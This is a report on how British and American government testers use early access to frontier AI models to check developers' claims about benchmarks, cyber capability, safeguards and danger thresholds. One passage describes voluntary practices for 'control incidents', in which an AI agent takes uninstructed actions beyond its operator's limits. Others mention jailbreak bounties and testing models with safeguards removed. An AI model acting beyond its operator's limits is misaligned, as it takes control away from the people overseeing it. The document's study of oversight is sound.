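# How governments use early access to frontier AI models to check what developers claim

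## What do AI developers claim in public, and why would a government want to check?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and most of what the public first learns about a new model comes from its developer. The developer publishes an announcement and usually a system card, which reports the developer's own tests of the model and sometimes outsiders' tests. Most governments have to take these documents on trust, at least until the model goes on sale.

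A few governments can do more because developers give them pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a model before its release to customers or the public. The British government does this through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. The institute's essay *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the renaming, lists independent verification of companies' claims about capability and safety among the purposes of the institute's work. It adds that the science is too new for the institute's tests to certify a system as safe.

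The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that developers had still not released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN's Hadas Gold that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the companies it deals with (*Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government. Since June 2026, its Director has also decided, under Executive Order 14409, which models exceed a classified threshold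 of cyber capability.

What a tester learns depends heavily on which version of a model the developer provides. Versions can differ in their safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same model apart from the safeguards on Fable 5, the version for general use. Anyone who tests Fable 5 therefore measures the model and its filters together. If a model is open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the trained parameters, anyone with the hardware can run and test it without asking the developer.

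### Five kinds of claim

The simplest claim to state is a benchmark score, a model's result on a fixed set of problems. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives two scores. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for carrying hidden reasoning from one step to the next. It scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Both scores are real, but only the standard setup allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. OpenAI mentions its choice of setup in a footnote but leaves out the lower score.

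The same announcement contains a second example, more relevant to a security ministry. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also built a version of the test from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. The drop may simply mean that the newer flaws are harder. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also fell, from 78.5% to 5.5%. The 39.0% score is more useful than the 100% to an official who wants to know what Astra could do with a flaw discovered next month.

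A developer can also point to what a model has done outside of tests. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, and wrote that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws. According to the company, all the major operating systems and browsers were affected. The company's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), is more careful. The figure of thousands is an extrapolation from 198 reports that contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those reports.

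Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers. Carlini and colleagues concede that this makes some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from the withheld documents. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had that exact text in April, but the hash cannot show that the flaw is as serious as the company thinks.

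Safety claims describe what a model will refuse to do or what its filters will stop. When Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public in June, it called the safeguards "now robust enough for a general release" (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026). The evidence was that outsiders in a bug bounty, which pays people for the weaknesses they find, spent over 1,000 hours without discovering a universal jailbreak (a single trick that defeats the safeguards across the board). External specialists then failed to find one too, according to the company's statement in ITPro.

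A researcher challenged the claim within days. According to Eduard Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs in question, and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging a complaint against itself, and it relied partly on a review of usage that outsiders could not repeat.

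A developer's claim that a model does not cross some danger threshold is even harder to check. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological risk: CB-1, for help with making known weapons, and CB-2, for help with novel ones. In its June system card, Anthropic put Mythos 5 at CB-1 and below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 also had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. A poor test result supports such a claim only if the testers drew out the model's best performance. Staff at the AI Security Institute wrote in their early essay that they were a long way from being able to say that of their own tests.

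Finally, developers make claims about how close AI has come to some milestone. Many people in the field watch for the point at which AI does AI research, since models that improve their successors could speed up everything else. Anthropic wrote in the July system card that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. In September, however, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed his company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI is roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, so testers have nothing definite to measure. ARC Prize, whose benchmark OpenAI had cited, declined to call Astra AGI.

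Some claims about AI progress are easy to check. OpenAI reported that Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. It published the proof, so any competent mathematician can check it line by line. A developer's claim that its models now do much of its AI research is harder to check, because the work happens inside the company and there is no proof to examine.

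### Why a claim may be too high or too low

Developers need customers and investors, and a reputation for having the strongest model helps attract both. The news agency AFP wrote in The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) that awe at Anthropic's technology is good for business and would add to the company's appeal if it went public, as was then rumoured. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* (2026) points out that OpenAI's talk of an AGI era also came ahead of a planned stock listing.

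Influence is another motive for developers' claims, including their warnings. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" over Mythos, according to Entrepreneur. The phrase normally means that a company shapes its industry's rules to suit itself, but here the critics meant that Anthropic was using safety warnings as marketing. Sacks also said that the world had "no choice but to take the cyber threat associated with Mythos seriously", according to an AFP report in The Star. The two positions are compatible, because a company can profit from a warning that is true.

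Developers' motives to understate what their models can do are easier to infer than to document. Gold reported that Mythos helped prompt the White House to consider a formal review of new models, and a developer that does not want such a review has a reason to play down its next model's abilities. Liability is another reason to understate, because if a company writes that its model can help make a weapon and somebody later uses it for that, the statement will turn up in court. A developer whose own policy requires costly precautions above a capability threshold also has some reason to find that its model falls just short. These incentives do not show that any company has understated its results.

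Developers' secrecy is better documented. The public learned of Mythos on 26 March 2026, before Anthropic had announced anything, because a configuration error exposed a draft blog post that called it "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" (SecureWorld, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity*, 2026). Anyone who relied on official statements would have underrated the company until April. Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI without making the limits visible to users. It later reversed this and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Before the reversal, an outsider who measured Fable 5's skill at that work could have mistaken its limited performance for its real ability.

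Developers can also make honest mistakes. They do not fully know what their models can do, since users find new ways to get more out of them after release. So a government that tests a claim should not expect to find exaggeration every time. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* (2026) summarises AISI's mixed results for Mythos Preview, which beat all its predecessors at cyber tasks but could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself.

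### How an error gets into a national estimate

Governments try to estimate how far other countries have come in technologies that matter for security. These estimates are mostly secret, so outsiders can't follow a particular AI claim all the way into a particular estimate. They can follow the first steps, though, and Astra's benchmark score is a good example.

The comparison that spread after the launch was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) explains that those figures come from different setups. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. The outlet admitted that its launch coverage had made this mistake. An analyst in another capital who read the faulty comparison in several newspapers might think it was well confirmed, even though every report relied on the same announcement. The analyst might then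 write that American models went from near failure to near perfection in a single generation, and a minister might get a summary that doesn't mention the setups.

The resulting estimate puts a rival closer than it really is to a decisive capability, meaning one that would give a state a large and lasting advantage, such as breaking into defended networks at will. A government that believes the estimate may rush its own programme or cut corners on safety because it thinks there is no time left. This can happen even if the developer did not lie. OpenAI's number, for example, was accurate under the conditions in its footnote.

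Governments can also err by dismissing developers' claims, though the suspicion behind this is reasonable. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent can verify them. He noted that some early outside tests made Mythos look like a version of Anthropic's previous model tuned for a few benchmarks. His advice is decent for a newspaper reader but works less well for a ministry, which has to decide what to do in the meantime. A ministry that treats the claim as marketing is in effect assuming that little has changed, and if the claim proves true, it has lost weeks in which it could have been patching its systems. American officials did not wait, and within days of the announcement the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve met the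 heads of the largest US banks to discuss Mythos, according to reports relayed by The Star.

Later events do not always settle who was right. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that Anthropic had held that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model like Mythos, then released a public version in under three months. A sceptic can conclude that the danger was always exaggerated, while Anthropic says the safeguards improved. A foreign government with only the public record has little evidence for deciding whether the model is less capable than advertised or just as capable but behind better filters.

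### Three ways of knowing

A government can learn about a frontier model from the developer's public claims, from private briefings, or from its own tests. All three happened with Mythos Preview. Anthropic published its claims and, as Gold reported, briefed senior US officials on the model's capabilities. AISI ran its own tests.

A private briefing can include information the developer cannot publish, such as details of unpatched flaws. This may be very useful to the officials who must protect the affected systems. But the developer still has the same motives as it does in public, and officials hear about the tests it chose to run. They can ask harder questions than a journalist could, yet they are still relying on the developer's word unless they can also examine the evidence.

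When a government tests a model, its own staff, rather than the developer, choose the tasks and how many attempts the model gets. They see the failures as well as the successes. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can also see what a model can do with fewer restrictions. The developer still has some control because it supplies the model. Very few governments can test closed models before release. The rest get only the companies' announcements and sometimes a briefing.

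## What do the US and UK testing agreements give the governments?

The British and US governments get early access to frontier models through voluntary agreements with developers. Much of the public information about the terms comes from announcements and short memoranda. These documents are fairly clear about what testers may receive but much vaguer about what developers must provide, and they do not specify what happens if a developer stops cooperating.

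### The American agreements

The first two agreements date from 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which records what two parties intend to do, usually without creating legal duties. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described these memoranda as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI would each give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and would work with it on research into how to measure and reduce risks. NIST did not define a "major new model", so a company might be able to decide for itself that an update was too small to count.

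In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI. Officials explained the change as a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make the centre permanent, said it had kept many of its functions. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI then renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

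NIST gave different reasons for the testing in its two announcements. In 2024 it wrote mainly about safety, and it planned to collaborate closely with the British institute in suggesting safety improvements to the companies. In 2026 it wrote about national security and did not mention the British institute. It also expected the agreements to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". So the US government seems to want early access both to find out whether a particular model is dangerous and to judge how American companies compare with foreign ones.

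Under the 2026 agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. The later test matters because the developer may have changed the filters in the meantime. NIST said that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but it did not say that CAISI can require them to do so.

NIST is a measurement institute, and other agencies hold much of the government's knowledge of weapons and hacking. Evaluators from those agencies may take part in the tests. They also send feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so these experts can use classified material.

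NIST's total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 is hard to interpret because it combines assessments made before and after release, and NIST did not list the models or state how long each test took. Forty quick checks of public models would be much less useful to the government than ten long studies of unreleased ones.

### The British agreements

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry then responsible for AISI, agreed memoranda with three developers and published the texts. The earliest, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), has one relevant sentence, in which the two sides agree to continue AISI's research with Anthropic on capabilities and security risks. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is looser and only lists things the parties may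 do, including a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. Neither memorandum commits the developer to give AISI access to unreleased models.

Google DeepMind promised more in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which commits the company to giving AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The company also agrees to exchange information about signs of accelerating AI progress, which an outside government would find very hard to learn from announcements. The memorandum runs for 36 months, until about the end of 2028. It does not define priority technical access, which could mean anything from months with an unreleased model to a few days' head start on a finished product.

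All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and they mostly cover matters other than testing. For example, OpenAI and the government were to explore data centres in Britain, and Google was to explore a version of its Gemini model for government departments. A ministry that hopes for investment and software from a company has some reason to avoid a dispute with it over a test. The Google memorandum includes a clause that taking part will not help or harm the company in competitions for government contracts, but this only partly addresses the problem.

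In practice AISI has received more than the memoranda promise, since Anthropic's has only one sentence on the subject and OpenAI's only lists possibilities. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions two years of earlier collaboration, including model testing, and announces a separate research agreement under which the two share data and publish together. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they had worked with both AISI and CAISI to strengthen their safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* says the companies gave the government testers deep access to their systems so that the testers could attack the defences.

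Microsoft made agreements with both governments in May 2026. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes a different programme for each. With CAISI in the US, Microsoft will develop methods for adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke misuse and unexpected behaviour, along with shared datasets and repeatable procedures. With AISI in the UK, it will study how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. Microsoft expects the work to include tests of its own frontier models but does not specify whether AISI will get those models before release.

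Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told MPs on 8 July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI cooperate with AISI (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He said AISI had evaluated all of these companies' recent "core frontier models" before deployment, though he could not speak for the first generation. He also said that no other country outside the United States had such access to closed models.

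Narayan had been less open earlier in the year. In January, he was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. He replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such things. In March, he gave a similar answer about xAI's Grok, citing "commercial and security sensitivities". Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records both answers. In April, he did say that over 30 models had been tested, but the public still cannot tell whether xAI, which has an agreement with CAISI, has ever given AISI an unreleased model.

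### The terms side by side

The table below sets out the terms. "Unsettled" marks a point that the published documents leave open.

| | CAISI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Agreements with developers. Jackson called the 2024 memoranda non-binding. Unsettled: the legal status of the renegotiated and 2026 agreements. | Voluntary memoranda that state they are not legally binding. Unsettled: the terms of the Microsoft agreement and of the testing arrangements themselves. |
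| What the developer must supply | Under the 2024 memoranda, major new models before and after release. Unsettled: which models count, how early they must arrive, and whether CAISI can require a version without safeguards. | Nothing that AISI can enforce. Google DeepMind promises "priority technical access". Unsettled: what that includes, and what the other companies have promised. |
| Who chooses the tests | CAISI runs the evaluations, and staff of other agencies may join. Unsettled: whether a developer can exclude a test. | AISI runs the evaluations. Unsettled: whether a developer can exclude a test. |
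| Confidentiality | The agreements allow classified testing. Unsettled: what CAISI must keep secret for the company. | Ministers have declined to name models under test. Unsettled: what AISI must keep secret for the company. |
| Right to publish | Unsettled. | The research agreement with Google DeepMind provides for joint publications. Unsettled: whether AISI may publish test results over a developer's objection. |
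| Power to delay a release | NIST announced none. | None, as Narayan told MPs. |

Some of the unsettled points affect how much readers can conclude from a test result. Suppose a developer can rule out any test that would take longer than a week. If testers then report finding nothing alarming, a reader who knows about the limit will draw a weaker conclusion than one who doesn't.

### Where practice has fallen short

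The AI Security Institute (AISI) began work in November 2023, but the first test results it published, in May 2024, came from models that were already public. Its *Fourth progress report* announced these results, which covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous behaviour. This alone does not show that companies withheld unreleased models, since AISI may have tested some without publishing the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wrote *Safety first?* the week before an international summit in Seoul. The paper argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide assurance that AI systems were safe, and called for legal powers to replace voluntary access.

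By 2026 AISI was getting models before release, and the complaints were about the quality of the access. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, said at the July hearing that AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He also said it had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because its testing period was compressed. Narayan disputed the suggestion that AISI had been unable to evaluate these models, pointed to the results in the developers' own safety documents, and offered the committee more detail. His reply supports the view that AISI tested the models, but it does not address Maynard's points about the final configuration and the lack of time.

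Two months later AISI had a worse problem, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving any organisation outside the United States access to it.

The US agreements have fallen short in how many developers they cover. For twenty months after August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only developers with announced agreements. If CAISI tested unreleased models from Google DeepMind or xAI during that time, it did so under undisclosed arrangements. Meta still had no announced agreement in May 2026.

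### Should access stay voluntary?

Narayan defended the voluntary system on the grounds that it works. He told MPs that, to his knowledge, no country, or at least none outside the United States, had used the law to obtain models before release. All three companies he named let AISI test their models even though, he said, none of them is incorporated in Britain or trains its models there. This is not entirely accurate for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, although its parent company, Google, is American. Narayan credited the skill of AISI's staff for the companies' cooperation and asked why Britain should replace a method that was producing results with one that might not. He did not rule out legislation later.

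The companies also benefit from the agreements. Microsoft wrote that only institutions like CAISI and AISI, and the agencies they work with, have the expertise needed to test for national security risks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers would much rather learn about a weakness privately from a government laboratory than from a hacker after launch.

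Defenders of voluntary access can also claim that it is quick. NIST wrote that it drafted the CAISI agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. A law would have to specify which models it covered and when a developer had to supply them, and those rules could be out of date within a year.

They can also argue that it makes companies more candid. Engineers may show a research partner an embarrassing failure that they would hide from a regulator who could fine them. The deep access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in 2025 fits this argument but doesn't prove it. If Narayan is right that no country has tried compulsion, nobody can yet compare how open the same companies would be under it.

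Because access is voluntary, developers can withdraw it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who otherwise think AISI has been highly effective, point out that it relies on the companies' goodwill. Narayan himself called Britain's access "very tenuous". Depending on companies for access may also affect how testers behave while they have it. An institute that needs an invitation to test the next model has a reason to soften its findings about the current one, even if no company makes a threat. There is no public evidence that AISI has done this, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

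A second objection is that the testers cannot act on what they find. Narayan, the minister, agreed when Maynard suggested that Britain could not stop a model from being released. He added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either, so it had to prepare its defences rather than hope to contain the technology. His argument is fair for open-weight models but less persuasive for closed ones, because the company keeps control of a closed model and could hold it back if a government had the power to ask.

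The events of autumn 2026 weaken the case for both voluntary testing and a British law requiring access. In September the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Narayan was more cautious than in July. He said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The voluntary system was as fragile as its critics had warned. But if the reports are right, the interruption came from Washington, and a British law would not have removed that pressure. It would have left American companies with a British legal duty that conflicted with a request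 from their own government.

### The British proposals for a law

Campaigners have wanted to give AISI legal powers for some time. In a 2025 briefing, the campaign group ControlAI proposed turning it into an independent regulator for frontier AI, and said the government had already promised to make it a statutory body. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, was more hesitant. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, it accepted that Britain might eventually need a regulator for frontier AI, but noted a debate about whether to wait, since safety standards and the science of the risks were both immature. One option was to give ministers temporary powers in the meantime.

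The Ada Lovelace Institute returned to the subject in July 2026, five days after Narayan's evidence. It now credited AISI with world-class technical ability but found it disconnected from any regulatory action. It wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for public release and intervene when harm appeared, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

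The committee that had questioned Narayan, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The MPs praised AISI but noted that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI sees new models before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. The last of these is the most relevant to checking developers' claims, because at present the company decides what to do if AISI's measurements contradict its safety claim.

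The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the MPs want a regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification of safety claims, delay or prohibit a release, and pause high-risk training. AISI would continue to supply technical evidence. This separation would partly help to keep companies candid, because their engineers could go on talking to AISI as researchers, although they would know that its evidence might reach the regulator.

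The committee's own report shows a weakness in the proposal, which is that firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. The usual answer is to regulate whoever sells into the country, as Australia plans to do. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that frontier AI companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, and that a new regulator would enforce the rule. An Australian parliamentary committee suggested that companies training abroad could satisfy the rule through the international network of AI safety institutes, so AISI's tests might one day count towards Australian requirements. None of this is law yet. A company could also respond by selling its best models elsewhere, and the country would then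 lose both access to those models and the chance to test them.

British ministers had not accepted compulsory access by the start of December 2026, so it remained voluntary. In October Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. They deal with reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, so they would help officials only after something had gone wrong. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, later told MPs that independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage risks. He hopes for an international agreement on this at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. In the meantime he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near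 'Tipping Point'*.

### The American bills

The executive branch created CAISI, and Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explains. A later administration could therefore change its purpose again or close it, despite its agreements. Obernolte called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to set up a new agency, and the White House has supported putting the centre into law. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that this was an important part of the administration's plans for AI. However, he wanted CAISI to concentrate on writing standards, so making it permanent would not necessarily lead to more testing.

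Several bills would make CAISI permanent. Four senators, two from each party, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The bill would establish CAISI in law and make it easier for the federal government to hire technical AI experts. In June Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, two days after the executive order that set up the NSA's separate process. Their draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. That could partly address the complaint that the centre lacks the staff and computing power of the companies it tests, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Later that month the House science committee advanced an Obernolte bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call's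 *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

Making CAISI permanent would not automatically give it a right to see developers' models. According to FedScoop, under the June draft the centre would write voluntary guidelines and evaluate AI systems. Large developers would have to report critical safety incidents, which is different from supplying a model for testing. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee and a sponsor of the February bill, published principles for AI regulation that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

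The November 2026 elections made some kind of legislation more likely. The Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, and some Republican senators also favour action on AI. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. His administration does support a permanent CAISI, so Congress is more likely to make the centre permanent than to force developers to give it their models.

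## What do classified briefings and classified tests add?

A developer's private briefing is still the developer's own account, but it can look as reliable as a government's classified test to a minister who reads about both in documents marked secret.

### What developers tell officials in private

The best-known briefing is the one Anthropic gave senior US officials on Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. If a company shares details of unpatched flaws in such a briefing, a government with its own skilled hackers can confirm that the flaws are real.

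Officials have a harder time learning from a briefing how far one company is ahead of the others. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said that Anthropic's Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs, but that the company had played it up as spectacularly beyond every other model. It did much better than its rivals on some of the tests he knew of and only a little better on others. Stamos was campaigning against restrictions on the model, so he had a reason to play it down. Still, Anthropic cannot brief officials on its competitors' unreleased models, so an official who hears only from Anthropic may misjudge Mythos's lead even after learning a great deal about the model.

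OpenAI briefed the US government before announcing GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026. The company wrote that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the first release to a small group of partners. There is less public evidence about Google's briefings, although its memorandum with the British government provides for the two to exchange information on signs that AI progress is accelerating.

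The latest disclosures concern cryptography, the mathematics that scrambles data so that only the intended reader can recover it. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some encryption in current use. The agencies did not identify the companies or the encryption. The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

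Days earlier, Anthropic had announced that its models had found a new theoretical attack on mathematical problems used in encryption, though it wasn't yet practical. This may be one of the discoveries the agencies meant. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed a statement supporting the NSA's advice, but this doesn't show that all three had made a discovery. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, which also signed, wrote: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports both the announcement and Prince's comment.

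A mathematical discovery is unusually suitable for a briefing because the listener can check it. The NSA's many codebreakers can work through a new method without access to the model that found it. The agencies concluded that the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat, but they reached this assessment with the companies, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of it the NSA worked out for itself.

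Developers can also tell officials about incidents that no test of the finished model would reveal. On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want developers to share incidents and near-misses with the NSA and CAISI. (CAISI had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a recent executive order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) Because reporting is voluntary, a year without reports could mean that there were no incidents or that companies had not reported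 them.

Training plans are also something officials can learn only by asking. Tests measure existing models, but a government trying to predict where AI will be in a year would also want to know what the company intends to build next and how much computing power it has set aside. The company might change its plans, and officials would have trouble telling a change of plan from a claim that was never realistic.

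In all these cases the developer chooses what to present. If OpenAI had briefed officials on Astra's perfect ExploitBench score and left out the much lower score on newer flaws, what it said would have been true, but officials would have greatly overestimated the model. Secrecy makes this worse in one respect, because rival companies and academics cannot point out the omission. Officials can partly compensate by asking for a test's raw records, including the failures, or by repeating part of the test.

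### What secret questions add

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, has tested Anthropic's models since April 2024. It ran the tests in a top-secret environment to find out whether the models would reveal information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic could not have done this alone, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret by law. Its staff could ask a model about weapon design but would often be unable to tell whether the answer was right.

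The NNSA and Anthropic later developed a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. The public could learn something from the collaboration without seeing the secret questions, but had to rely on Anthropic's figure.

Secret questions also help even when the correct answers are not secret. If the questions have never left a government laboratory, they are unlikely to be in a model's training data, and the developer is unlikely to have tuned the model for them. In a cyber test, the agency can also use material it could never publish, such as copies of systems it has to defend or flaws that only it knows about.

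To keep these advantages, the agency has to control where the model runs. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read the questions, which would then stop being secret after a few rounds of testing. Running the model inside a secure government facility avoids this, but then the developer has to trust the government with its most valuable product.

Classified tests can also be flawed. Researchers regularly find wrong answers and broken tasks in public benchmarks because anyone can examine them, but only cleared people with the time and skill can check a classified benchmark.

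### The process in Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a US government procedure for classified tests of cyber capability (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, 60 days to set it up in consultation with other officials.

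They first had to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities". Section 3 does not mention chemical or biological weapons, or AI that does AI research. The benchmark would therefore not help check Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 fell below the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical risk, which was one of its least certain claims.

The Director of the NSA sets the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cyber policy), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn how its model did but has no right to the results.

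A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is above the threshold. Someone has to measure the model to find out, but the order provides for government access only to covered models. Officials could rely on the developer's own results or use a separate testing agreement such as CAISI's. If they rely on the developer, a company that underestimates its model could mistakenly keep it out of the classified test.

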